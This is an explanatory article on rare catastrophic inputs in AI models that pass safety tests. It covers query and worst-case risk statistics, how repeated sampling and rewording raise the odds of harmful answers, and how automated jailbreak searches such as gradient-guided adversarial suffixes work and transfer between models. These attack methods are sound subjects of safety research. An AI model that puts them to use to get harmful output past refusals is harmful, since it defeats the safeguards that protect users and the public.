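# Rare Catastrophic Inputs in AI Models That Pass Their Safety Tests

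## What are rare catastrophic inputs, and how can a good average hide them?

A language model is a program that replies to text with more text. Companies that release such models train them to refuse harmful requests, such as a request to write an email that tricks people into handing over their banking details. Suppose a model refuses this request in nearly every wording, whether blunt, polite, misspelt or in French, but writes the email when given a handful of other wordings that may look no different to a human reader. Those few wordings are rare bad inputs, and researchers call such inputs catastrophic when the possible harm is grave enough. A tester who tries a few hundred wordings and averages the results will most likely report that the model refuses.

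The email request comes from StrongREJECT, a standard set of harmful requests. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put these requests to five openly available models. They point out that chance affects both which input a person sends and which answer the model gives. At each step of an answer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The same request can therefore get a refusal one time and a finished email the next.

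### The quantities

Every measurement in this field starts with a judge, a model or rule that decides whether an output counts as harmful. The function $h(x,o)$ equals 1 if the judge counts output $o$ to input $x$ as harmful, and 0 if not. Angell and colleagues used a judge that scores answers from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and they counted scores of 0.75 and above as harmful. A different threshold could have changed their rates.

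The query risk of an input is the probability that this one fixed input, sampled once, yields the harmful behaviour:

$$q(x)=\Pr_{o\sim M(x)}\big[h(x,o)=1\big]$$

$M(x)$ is the model's probability distribution over answers to $x$. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the query risk the elicitation probability. This probability depends on the model's settings as well as the words of the prompt. One such setting is temperature, which controls how random each draw is. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) sampled one model on one prompt at two temperatures. They saw no harmful answers at 0.7 and four at 1.0. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most likely token, so the query risk of any input is either 0 or 1.

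An input distribution $D$ is a stated population of inputs, for example all the prompts that users send in a month, or all the rewordings of the email request. The average risk is the mean query risk over that population:

$$R(D)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[q(x)\big]$$

A model's average risk is defined only for a specified input distribution $D$. It will be far lower over all of a chatbot's traffic, much of which is presumably about recipes and homework, than over harmful requests alone.

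The worst-query risk is the highest query risk among $n$ inputs drawn from $D$:

$$W_n=\max_{i\le n}\,q(x_i)$$

Jones and colleagues add two more measures. Behaviour frequency is the share of inputs whose query risk exceeds some threshold, so it picks out inputs that fail routinely. Aggregate risk is the probability that at least one harmful output appears when $n$ inputs get one answer each:

$$A_n=1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(1-q(x_i)\big)$$

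This one can be high even when no single input is dangerous, because small risks add up.

A jailbreak is an input built to make a model do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Researchers usually score a jailbreaking method by its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which the method gets a harmful answer within $k$ tries. For $m$ requests:

$$\mathrm{ASR}_k=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{at least one of } k \text{ tries on request } j \text{ gets a harmful answer}\big]$$

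The attack success rate depends heavily on $k$, the number of tries per request. If every try on every request has an independent 1% chance of working, the expected attack success rate is 1% with one try and 63% with a hundred.

### What counts as catastrophic

*Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the Alignment Research Center, a group that works on the theory of AI safety, gives the strictest definition. A behaviour is catastrophic if it must never occur in the real world, and an input is catastrophic if it would lead to such a behaviour. Its example is an engineering assistant that suggests an action resulting in large-scale harm, such as building a doomsday device.

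Experiments rarely measure catastrophic failures, partly because nobody has a good judge for them. The Alignment Research Center says it does not know how to build a detector that would have a reasonable chance of catching all catastrophes and would almost never flag a useful model. Researchers therefore count milder things. Jones and colleagues motivate their work with risks where a single failure can be catastrophic, and they test requests about dangerous chemical and biological substances. But one of their stand-ins for a useful answer is the appearance of a single telling keyword anywhere in the output. Angell and colleagues apply their method to hallucination (invented facts) and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) as well as to harmful requests. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) probably uses the loosest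 count. It treats any output that the judge does not label safe and coherent as a failure, so gibberish is counted along with harmful instructions.

This means that one study's failure rate cannot substitute for another's, and that a measured rate of "harmful" answers is not a rate of catastrophes. The experiments are still useful, because the statistics of rare events work the same way whatever the event is.

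### Two models with the same average

Two models can fail in different ways and still have the same average risk of 1 in 10,000 over the same input distribution. In a diffuse model, every input produces a failure in 1 of 10,000 sampled outputs, on average. In a concentrated model, one input in 10,000 produces a failure every time and the rest never do.

| | Diffuse model | Concentrated model |
|---|---|---|
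| Average risk | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Chance of a failure over 10,000 fresh inputs, one answer each | 63% | 63% |
| Chance of a failure over 10,000 tries of one random wording | 63% | 0.01% |
| Worst-query risk among 10,000 fresh inputs | 1 in 10,000 | 63% chance that it is 1, otherwise 0 |
| Share of inputs that fail more than half the time | none | 1 in 10,000 |

An ordinary user who types one question and reads one answer faces the same risk with either model and can't tell which one they are using. A tester who works the same way can't tell either. One answer to a fresh prompt has a 1-in-10,000 chance of failure in both cases, so a benchmark that samples each prompt once will produce the same spread of results for both models, however many prompts it contains. This is the main way a good average hides catastrophic inputs. Even an accurate average doesn't show whether a particular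 prompt makes the model fail every time.

The two models respond differently to repeated requests. If someone sends the email request to the diffuse model 10,000 times without changing a letter, the chance that it refuses every time is $0.9999^{10{,}000}$, about 37%, which leaves a 63% chance of at least one harmful answer. Repeating the request to the concentrated model is nearly useless, because the model refuses every time unless the wording was a bad one from the start. Varying the wording works better. If each new version amounts to a fresh draw from the input distribution, 10,000 versions again give a 63% chance of at least one harmful answer. A success is also more useful than with the diffuse model, because a wording that works once on the concentrated model will work again for anyone who copies it.

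For a developer, the difference mostly affects how useful a bug report is. If a user of the diffuse model reports a harmful answer, the developer can rerun the prompt and will almost certainly get a refusal. Blocking that prompt would achieve almost nothing, because it is no riskier than the others. The developer has to reduce the risk across all prompts, through more training or a separate filter on outputs. Even for a single prompt, it takes about 30,000 samples without a harmful answer to show, with 95% confidence, that the risk has dropped below where it started.

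The concentrated model is much easier to debug, at least at first. The developer can reproduce the fault on the first attempt, then block the input that triggers it and check the fix in seconds. But if one in 10,000 inputs is bad and users could plausibly send a billion different inputs, 100,000 of them are bad, and the patch has fixed only one. Patching makes real progress only if the bad inputs share a cause, so that fixing one also fixes others.

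Broadwater contrasts breadth in testing (many prompts, one or a few samples each) with depth (the same prompts sampled many times) and argues that standard benchmarks neglect depth. That is right for diffuse faults, but depth helps very little when a fault is concentrated. Broadwater's main prompt set has about 90 prompts, and a random set of that size would have less than a 1% chance of containing a one-in-10,000 input, no matter how often each prompt was sampled.

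Real models seem to mix the two patterns. Angell and colleagues found requests for which a harmful answer turned up only after 10,000 or more samples, which looks diffuse. They also found that innocent rewordings can change the query risk by orders of magnitude, which points towards concentration. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) compares 34 models on clinical questions and gives a medical example of concentration. When the models answered without reference material, more than half of them made a high-risk error on each of the 15 worst questions, and 33 of the 34 (97%) did so on the very worst. Many models picked the same clinically undesirable answer. The mean rate of high-risk errors per question was 12.0%, so these errors were not rare in the sense of the invented models, and the percentages count models rather than repeated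 answers from one model. Still, the average understates the risk for a patient whose case resembles one of those 15 questions, and asking a second model offers little protection.

### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a developer runs $n$ independent tests and sees no failure. If the true failure probability is $p$, a clean run has probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

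$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

A thousand tests without a failure therefore give an upper bound of about 0.3%. Nazeri and colleagues use a two-sided version of this calculation, the Clopper-Pearson interval, which splits the 5% between overestimates and underestimates. It gives an upper bound of about $3.7/n$, or 0.37% for a thousand tests.

The bound's scope depends on what the developer sampled. A thousand answers to one prompt bound the query risk of that prompt, the case Nazeri and colleagues treat. A thousand prompts drawn from $D$, with one answer each, bound the average risk over $D$. Neither result bounds the worst-query risk across the population, and the concentrated model would pass the thousand-prompt test about 90% of the time. The calculation also assumes independent tests. Broadwater warns that repeated outputs from a live service may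 be correlated, for instance through transient effects in the servers, and the uncertainty is then larger than the formula gives.

If a popular chatbot receives two billion prompts a day, a bound of 0.3% on its failure rate allows up to six million failures a day. A true rate of one in a million would still cause about 2,000 failures a day, and a thousand-prompt test would miss it 999 times out of 1,000. A model can easily average one failure per million prompts across all traffic, for example if one prompt in a thousand asks for something harmful and the model complies with one in a thousand of those.

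Two billion messages a day is now a conservative figure. According to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, just over 700 million weekly users were sending ChatGPT over 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users. If each sends as many messages as users did in 2025, they send roughly 4.3 billion a day, and a one-in-a-million fault would occur about 4,300 times a day. This extrapolation is crude, but people may use the service more as they get used to it. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded*, users sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start.

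These are expected counts, which are easy to confuse with probabilities. Angell and colleagues consider a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million risk of a harmful output, and a footnote in their paper puts the chance of at least one harmful output in a day at about 1. That is the expected number of harmful outputs. The chance of at least one is 63%, rising to 99.9% over a week. The error doesn't affect their argument that the rare event will eventually happen at this scale.

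To show with 95% confidence that the average failure rate is below one in a million, a developer needs about three million tests with no failures, or about 4.7 million if one of them fails. ChatGPT's users sent three million messages in under two minutes in 2025. The evaluation sets that Jones and colleagues describe contain hundreds to thousands of queries. A set that small would miss rare failures even if it matched real use perfectly, and real test sets don't, because what people ask changes over time. Larger tests would also need more human review. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand would raise about 3,000 false alarms over three million tests, and someone would have to read every flagged answer to find any real failures.

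Some researchers try to get round the cost by forecasting large-scale risk from the query risks seen in small tests.

### Chance encounters and deliberate search

These calculations assume that inputs arrive at random, but some people deliberately look for bad ones. The Alignment Research Center lists both cases among the ways a model can fail after its developers have trained it against known bad inputs. Users may encounter inputs that nobody considered, or they may search for bad inputs with more resources than the developers used.

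For people who encounter a failure by accident, the right measure is how often failures happen. Multiplying the average risk over real traffic by the volume of traffic gives the number of people who will encounter one. A developer can estimate that average by sampling the traffic.

The diffuse and concentrated models fail equally often in ordinary use, but the concentrated one is much more useful to a criminal searching for an input that works. If each try costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $s$, independently of the others, the expected cost of the first success is $c/s$. Suppose each try costs a tenth of a cent. A fraudster who wants the deceptive email from the diffuse model expects to pay ten dollars for it, must spot the one useful answer among 10,000, and pays about the same again for every further email. With the concentrated model, blindly rewording the request also costs about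 ten dollars for the first success, but the fraudster then has a wording that works every time, at a tenth of a cent per use, and can post it online.

Few serious attackers search blindly for catastrophic inputs. The Alignment Research Center suggests treating a red team (people or programs that look for failures as an attacker would) as a process that generates inputs with its own distribution. The probability that the red team hits a catastrophic input can then be calculated with the same formula as average risk, using the red team's distribution in place of the users'. But ordinary traffic changes fairly slowly, whereas an attacker can change the distribution at will, learns from each refusal, and may adopt a better method next month. An estimate for one red team therefore may not hold for attackers with different methods or budgets.

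A failure can be extremely rare in ordinary use and still be easy to find, if the searcher has a method that leads towards it. But a failure that is common in ordinary use can't be hard to find, because anyone can send ordinary prompts. If ordinary use produces the failure an attacker wants once in 10,000 prompts, the attacker needs no more than about 10,000 tries on average to get it.

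## How much does rewording or repeating a request change the risk?

The easiest way to look for a harmful answer is to send the same request again. Angell and colleagues tested this on five small open models with 313 StrongREJECT requests and no added jailbreaks. They first took one greedy answer (temperature zero) to each request. They then drew 10,000 answers to each request at temperature 1.0 and counted the requests that got at least one harmful answer.

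| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The greedy figures rest on very few requests, since 1.6% of 313 is five and 0.3% is one. The other column counts requests that produced at least one harmful answer in 10,000 tries, so a request that produced one counts as much as a request that produced 5,000. The chance of getting a harmful answer by sending Llama-3.1-8B one of these requests once is therefore much lower than 74%. The 74% applies to someone who asks 10,000 times, which a short script can do.

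### Why more samples can reverse a ranking

With $k$ samples for each of $m$ requests, the expected share of requests that get a harmful answer is

$$S_k=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\Big[1-\big(1-q(x_j)\big)^k\Big]$$

The share of requests that get at least one harmful answer over repeated samples depends on how a model's risk is spread over the requests. Suppose model A has a query risk of 1 in 100 on 10% of requests and no risk on the rest, while model B has a query risk of 1 in 5,000 on 60% of requests and no risk on the rest. With ten samples per request, the share is about 1% for A and 0.1% for B. With 1,000 samples, it is roughly 10% for both. With 10,000, it is still 10% for A but 52% for B.

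Something like this happened with two of the real models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which tie on greedy answers. When Angell and colleagues drew only a few samples per request, Llama gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen, but with 1,000 samples per request it gave them to more. Llama presumably has more requests with tiny risks, and Qwen more with sizeable ones.

Both rankings are correct. In the invented example, A's average risk is about eight times B's, so B is safer when many people each ask once. But B is less safe against an attacker who keeps retrying, because it will eventually answer more than half of the requests. If a safety ranking doesn't state the number of samples, readers can't tell which of these two situations it covers.

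Repetition also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake, and a single false alarm is enough to count a request as answered. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), for example, drew 100 answers to each of 50 unaltered requests and scored them in several ways. A rule that looks for refusal phrases gave a success rate of 100%, two other automatic evaluators gave 80% and 50%, and the author's informal reading gave about 42%.

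False alarms probably don't explain most of Angell and colleagues' result, because for 82% of the requests to Olmo, their judge flagged none of the 10,000 answers. If false alarms were equally likely on all of Olmo's refusals, their rate would have to be below about one in 50,000. But Llama may phrase its refusals in a way that the judge wrongly flags more often. Some of the flagged answers also look fairly harmless. One that scored 0.75 warns that forging a passport is illegal and then offers "general steps".

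Smaller studies tend to recommend far fewer samples. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that judging each prompt by a single answer misclassifies 7.6% of prompts. It recommends at least three samples per prompt for benchmarks and ten or more for deployment decisions. That many samples are enough to catch borderline prompts, which the model refuses about as often as it complies with them, but a request with a query risk of 1 in 1,000 would pass a ten-sample test 99% of the time.

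The same study found that refusals flipped between runs at a mean rate of 7.8% at temperature zero and 19.4% at temperature 1.0. As Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, rounding in the arithmetic and changes in server load can alter an answer, so query risk isn't always exactly 0 or 1 even with greedy decoding.

### Rewording a harmful request

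Repeating a request reveals its query risk, and rewording it can change that risk. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3, a model from xAI, write 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests (it declined to reword the other four, which concerned biosecurity). They asked it for paraphrases, not for attempts to trick a model. They then estimated the query risk of each version by importance sampling, which estimates the probability of a rare event from samples in which the event is common.

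The rewordings changed query risk by several orders of magnitude. One request was for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. Swapping in a few near-synonyms and reordering the sentence raised Phi-4's estimated query risk from 9.3 in 10 million to 0.19. Rewording the same request raised the estimate from about 1 in 8 million to 0.28 for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 1 in 5,000 to 0.45 for Qwen2.5-7B.

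Those results are for the worst of 25 rewordings, so they don't show the effect of a typical one. But if one wording in 26 has a query risk of 0.19, the mean over all 26 is still at least 0.7%, even if the other 25 are completely safe. A tester who measured only the original wording would have underestimated Phi-4's average risk on this request by a factor of nearly 8,000. An attacker who tried each of the 25 rewordings five times would have about a 65% chance of getting a harmful answer from Phi-4, compared with about 0.01% from sending the original 125 times. Automated attacks that try many variants of a prompt exploit this difference.

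Picking the highest of 25 estimates also favours estimates that are too high by chance. Angell and colleagues therefore checked the chosen rewordings directly by sampling 100 answers per wording for a subset of 100 requests. The share of requests that got at least one harmful answer rose from 11% with the original wording to 61% with the worst rewording for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4, and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. These results are the most convincing evidence in the experiment because they don't rely on the estimator and aren't inflated by picking the highest estimate.

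The very small starting values are much less certain, because 10,000 direct samples aren't enough to distinguish a risk of one in a million from one in a billion. One original request has an estimated risk of 5 in a trillion, which no practical amount of direct sampling could confirm. The main finding doesn't depend on the exact starting values. Even if we knew only that Phi-4's original request produced no failures in 10,000 samples, its risk would be below about 3 in 10,000, and a rise to 0.19 would still be more than 600-fold.

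Some rewordings also change what the request means. In one original request, the writer wants to dispute a credit card charge because it is the only way to "trick" a shop into a refund. Grok-3's version drops the trick and asks for help to proceed legally. Another rewording changes spying on people with a drone to monitoring them. A model that is more willing to answer the milder version may be responding sensibly, so part of the measured effect comes from the difference in meaning. The xenophobia example doesn't have this problem, because its rewording is, if anything, blunter than the original.

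Other studies find much smaller effects when they average over prompts. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) replaced the single word most closely tied to refusal in each harmful prompt. Small open models refused less often, but the harm score a judge gave their answers rose by at most 0.04. Evidently, a model that refuses less often doesn't necessarily give answers that are more useful for causing harm.

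*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tested dilemmas, such as rain falling on both an unframed watercolour and a dog in a waterproof coat. Rewording each of 262 prompts once produced no reliable average shift in the choices of four models. This is compatible with Angell and colleagues' findings, because if one rewording in 25 changes a model's behaviour completely, only about ten of the 262 rewordings would do so, too few to move the average much.

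### Format and wording in ordinary tasks

Researchers first noticed this fragility in ordinary tasks, where a wrong answer is easier to recognise than a harmful one. In 2024, Sclar and colleagues varied only the format of prompts, such as separators, capital letters and spacing, and accuracy shifted by as much as 76 percentage points (cited in Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, *The Illusion of Robustness*, 2026). In the same year, Mizrahi and colleagues reworded task instructions for 20 models on 39 tasks and found that the wording changed which models performed best (reviewed in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, 2026).

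Part of this effect came from the scoring. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) compared rigid answer matching with scoring by a language model. Accuracy was higher and varied little between wordings when a language model did the scoring, because rigid matching had marked correct answers wrong if they weren't in the expected form.

In *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase* (2026), Maiti and Chowdhury asked eight small open models to sort 4,000 news items into four categories and return the result in JSON, a strict data format. With the base prompt, 95% of Llama-3-8B's answers contained readable JSON. With one rewording, only 15% did, though the model mostly chose the same categories as before. A scorer that requires JSON would therefore understate the model's ability to classify news, but a program that needed the JSON would still have failed.

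Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, varied whole user queries instead of instructions and used performance on the worst wording as their main measure. GPT-4 wrote ten rewordings of each query, and people checked and corrected them. A GPT-4 model then estimated the probability that each answer beat a reference answer. Llama-2-70B-chat averaged 29.18% across the original queries and their rewordings. Counting only the best wording of each query raised that to 54.86%, and counting only the worst lowered it to 9.38%, a gap of 45.48 points.

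The researchers picked the best and worst wordings separately for each query, so no single style of writing produced either extreme. The gap also grows with the number of wordings tried. It averages 16.33 points with two, 33.60 with five and 45.48 with eleven, and would presumably keep growing with more. Some of the gap is chance, because a model that samples its answers would show a difference between its best and worst results even over eleven copies of one wording.

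Cao and colleagues tried to predict the bad wordings in advance and failed. The probability the model assigned to a wording did not identify the bad ones, and a classifier trained on the model's internal values did little better than guessing. When asked to choose between the best and worst wording of a query, Llama-2-70B-chat picked the better one 59% of the time, and the other models tested did so about half the time. Combining the model's predictions over all the wordings at each token did raise the 70B model's worst score, from 9.38% to 31.36%, but it took several times as much computation.

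### Steady averages and unstable answers

Zhang and colleagues kept the wording of each question the same but put meaningless text in front of it. They generated random strings of three to eight letters, filtered out common English words, and joined the strings into ten passages of 10,000 tokens each. The passages are irrelevant to every question, so a reliable model should answer as if they weren't there. The researchers tested eight models on up to 500 questions from each of four benchmarks, two multiple-choice (MMLU-Pro and GPQA) and two open-ended (Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA). For each question, they collected 20 answers from each model without a passage and 20 with one, two for each passage.

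For question $i$, let $\Delta_i$ be the model's accuracy with the nonsense minus its accuracy without it. Robustness tests usually report the mean of $\Delta_i$, where gains on some questions cancel losses on others. Zhang and colleagues add instability, which is the mean of $|\Delta_i|$, and worst-tail degradation, which is the mean drop in accuracy on the 10% of questions where it fell most. The table gives some of their results on MMLU-Pro, and every column after the first is in percentage points.

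| Model | Accuracy without nonsense | Mean change | Instability | Mean drop in the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0% | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0% | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

GPT-4.1 is the clearest case. Its overall accuracy didn't change, because gains on other questions offset a loss of about 20 points on the worst-hit tenth. Across the models, the most improved and most degraded tenths of the questions accounted for 88.3% of all the change. Overall accuracy did change in some cases, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro losing 5.9 points on SimpleQA and a small Gemini model gaining 8.5 on GPQA.

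With only 20 answers per condition, some questions will seem to get worse by luck. Zhang and colleagues estimated the size of this effect by resampling the answers given without nonsense, and subtracted it. For GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, the raw drop in the worst tenth of questions was 20.6 points, of which 10.6 were noise. To check the result, they picked the worst questions using half of the answers and measured the drop with the other half. That gave 12.0 points for GPT-5.5 and 29.0 for GPT-5.4, close to the corrected figures.

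Even a ten-token passage of nonsense produced measurable instability, and real web pages and unrelated questions had a similar effect. Results tended to change more on questions where a model was already unsure, but its uncertainty barely predicted whether they would get better or worse.

These are wrong answers to exam questions, and a refusal may be more or less stable than a calculation. The experiment still shows that a robustness test based on averages can miss large changes, even in a strong commercial model.

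### Do models share their bad wordings?

Most of the evidence suggests that different wordings break different models, so testers can't collect one list and reuse it for every model. Cao and colleagues found almost no query on which all seven of their models had the same worst wording. Agreement among all seven is a strict test, but agreement within model families was also little higher than chance. The three Llama models shared a worst wording on 2% of queries and the two Gemma models on 13%, compared with about 1% and 9% expected by chance with eleven wordings.

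They also compared how the models ranked all eleven wordings, using Kendall's W, a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1. It came to 0.24 for all seven models, 0.44 for the Llama family and 0.55 for the Gemma family, from which they conclude that agreement is stronger within a family. However, $W$ is higher for small groups even when the rankings are unrelated: for $k$ models its expected value is then $1/k$. The average correlation between pairs of models is a fairer comparison:

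$$\bar r=\frac{kW-1}{k-1}$$

This gives an agreement of 0.11 across all seven models, 0.16 within the Llama family and 0.10 within the Gemma family. Agreement is weak in all three groups and not much higher within a family.

Zhang and colleagues found even less overlap in newer models. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' question-by-question changes was 0.00. Noise can't explain this, because each model's own changes were fairly repeatable, with an average correlation of 0.73 between two halves of its data.

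The pattern is more mixed in Maiti and Chowdhury's experiment. One of their three rewordings disrupted the JSON output of both Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Another disrupted only Llama's, and the third disrupted Qwen's but not Llama's. Five of the eight models handled all three rewordings reasonably well. Angell and colleagues' examples are mixed too. Out of 25 rewordings of the xenophobia request, the same one was worst for Phi-4 and Qwen, but a different one was worst for Llama.

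In the clinical study, 33 of 34 models made a high-risk error on the same question. That is compatible with the results above, because the clinical study compared different questions, while the other studies compared wordings or added text. Models with similar training data may well share gaps in their knowledge but differ in which phrasings cause errors. A tester therefore can't learn much about one model from a list of bad wordings found on another.

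### Are newer and larger models steadier?

Increasing model size alone didn't reduce sensitivity to wording in Cao and colleagues' 2024 tests. The spread of scores across wordings was 13.3 points for the 7B Llama-2 model, 16.3 for the 13B and 15.6 for the 70B. Part of that increase may be a floor effect, since a model that scores badly on every wording has little room to vary.

Results from 2026 are somewhat better. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks and recorded the largest drop for each type of change. Claude Opus 4.5 dropped only 0.38 points with rewording, but 6.49 with typos and other word-level damage. GPT-5, with its reasoning set to a minimum, dropped 5.66 points with rewording and 9.32 with word-level damage. Romanou and colleagues conclude that frontier models are about as sensitive as smaller open ones,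 but their figures suggest that size helps somewhat. Averaged over all types of change, the drop was 11.45 points for the 8B version of Llama 3.1 and 5.72 for the 70B. They ran each test once, so some of the variation they attribute to wording is ordinary randomness. They also suggest that a language model's rewordings may be easier to handle than a human's, because the model standardises the language.

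Rabanser and colleagues tested agents, which are models that use tools such as a browser or a customer database to carry out tasks. They gave 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 five rewordings of each task. The latest models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, generally showed modest improvements in robustness to rewording. Larger models coped better with rewording but were often less consistent when they repeated the same task. The robustness score is total accuracy on the rewordings divided by total accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. A model can therefore get a perfect score even if rewording makes it fail ten tasks it had passed, as long as it also passes ten it had failed. Zhang and colleagues found this kind of cancellation, so the average improvement may not extend to the worst cases.

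In Zhang and colleagues' data, GPT-5.5 was the steadiest of the models that ran without reasoning, but GPT-5.4 did worse on MMLU-Pro than the older GPT-4.1. Letting GPT-5.4 reason briefly before answering closed most of its gap with GPT-5.5, but raising the reasoning effort from medium to high didn't reduce the worst drops any further. The later stages of training sometimes made these drops larger. The base version of Gemma 4 12B lost 24.5 points on its worst tenth of questions, while the version trained to follow instructions lost 40.7, even though it answered far more questions correctly overall.

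None of this measures how rewording changes the risk of harmful answers from a frontier model. Angell and colleagues tested small models that didn't use reasoning, and their estimator needs access to a model's weights, which outsiders don't have for closed models. Without the estimator, drawing 10,000 answers to each of their 7,725 rewordings would take about 77 million queries per model and would still miss most risks below 1 in 10,000. A developer could use the estimator on its own model with 500 samples per wording instead of 10,000.

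## How do automated searches find inputs that break a model?

Sampling thousands of answers to every wording of a request takes too much compute, so automated searches use optimisation to look for bad inputs where they are likely. A program proposes an input, measures how close the model came to failing, and uses the result to choose the next input.

The measuring step depends on the searcher's access to the model. With black-box access, the searcher sees only the answers, so two refusals look the same even if one prompt made a compliant answer a thousand times more likely than the other did. With white-box access, the searcher also has the model's weights and internal values, and can compute the probability of a compliant answer even when it is one in a billion. The search can then follow small increases in that probability long before any prompt succeeds.

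| Search method | Access | Signal it follows | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-guided suffixes | Weights | Probability of a compliant opening | Hundreds of thousands of candidate texts |
| Random variation of a request | Answers only | Whether each answer is harmful | Up to 10,000 answers per request |
| Attacker model that revises its own prompts | Answers only | A judge's score for each answer | Usually tens of answers per request |
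| Trained investigator model | Output probabilities in training, answers afterwards | Probability of a chosen answer | Thousands of training examples, then a few dozen prompts per request |

### Adversarial suffixes

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, left the harmful request as it was and had a program write an adversarial suffix, a string of tokens that follows the request and usually means nothing to a human reader. The program looks for the suffix $s$ with the lowest loss:

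$$\mathcal{L}(s)=-\log\Pr\big[\text{target opening}\mid\text{request}+s\big]$$

The target opening is a short phrase in which the model agrees to help and restates the request. A model that begins this way usually goes on to answer, so the searcher doesn't need to know what the harmful answer would contain, and the same kind of target works for any request. Zou and colleagues chose not to target only the first word, because a suffix could make the model start with an agreeable word by changing the subject.

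Text is hard to search because it is discrete. A program attacking an image classifier can darken a pixel very slightly and see whether that helps, but it can't change a token slightly. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{90}$ possible 20-token suffixes, and changing just one token of an existing suffix gives 640,000 options.

Gradients make the choice manageable. Inside the program, each token is a vector with a 1 in that token's place and 0 everywhere else. The gradient of the loss with respect to this vector estimates what would happen if token $v$ replaced the token at position $i$:

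$$\mathcal{L}(s')-\mathcal{L}(s)\approx\big(e_v-e_{s_i}\big)\cdot\nabla_{e_{s_i}}\mathcal{L}(s)$$

One pass through the model estimates the loss for all 640,000 possible token swaps. These estimates are unreliable because they hold only for tiny changes, and a token swap is a large change. Zou and colleagues' method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), therefore uses them only to make a shortlist. At each step, the program computes the true loss for 512 swaps from the shortlist, keeps the best, and repeats. A run of 500 steps tests 256,000 candidates, fewer than the 640,000 needed to check every possible swap once.

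A small change to the search can make the same model look far less safe. AutoPrompt, an older method, differs from GCG mainly in choosing one position at a time before comparing swaps. With the same number of candidates per step, AutoPrompt made Vicuna-7B, an open model, produce an exact harmful string in 25% of cases, while GCG did so in 88%.

Zou and colleagues also optimised single suffixes on 25 requests at once. With such a suffix added to 100 new requests, Vicuna-7B gave harmful answers to 98% of them and Llama-2-7B-Chat to 84%. Oddly, suffixes optimised for individual requests worked on only 56% of requests to Llama-2, so the joint search seems to have worked better on that model.

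### Do suffixes carry over to other models?

People who attack a commercial model usually don't have its weights, so they have to find a suffix on an open model and hope that it also works on the commercial one. Zou and colleagues tried this with 388 requests. One suffix, optimised on several versions of Vicuna and Guanaco, worked on 47.4% of the requests for GPT-3.5, 29.1% for GPT-4 and 1.8% for Claude 2. When they tried four suffixes on each request and counted it as a success if any of them worked, the figures rose to 86.6%, 46.9% and 2.1%. They suggest that the GPT models may have been more vulnerable than Claude 2 because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's outputs.

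One of the researchers then spent up to 30 seconds rewording by hand each request that GPT-3.5 had still refused. Nearly all of the reworded requests worked, which is consistent with the large effects of rewording in smaller models.

Later tests found much less transfer. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, used GCG on 13 open models. Suffixes found with the best combinations of source models from the 2023 experiments didn't, on average, raise the rate of harmful answers from Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat or Starling-7B-beta. Suffixes found on the 7B version of Llama-2 failed on the 13B version, and vice versa. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4.

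Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, generated 10,000 suffixes for each of four models to study what makes a suffix work on requests or models it wasn't made for. Some suffixes failed on the request they were made for but worked on others. Suffixes made on Llama 3.2, the harder target, worked better on Qwen than Qwen's did on Llama. Similarity of meaning between two requests explained less than 5% of the variation in whether a suffix that worked on one also worked on the other. A better predictor was how far the suffix moved the model's internal state away from a pattern associated with refusal.

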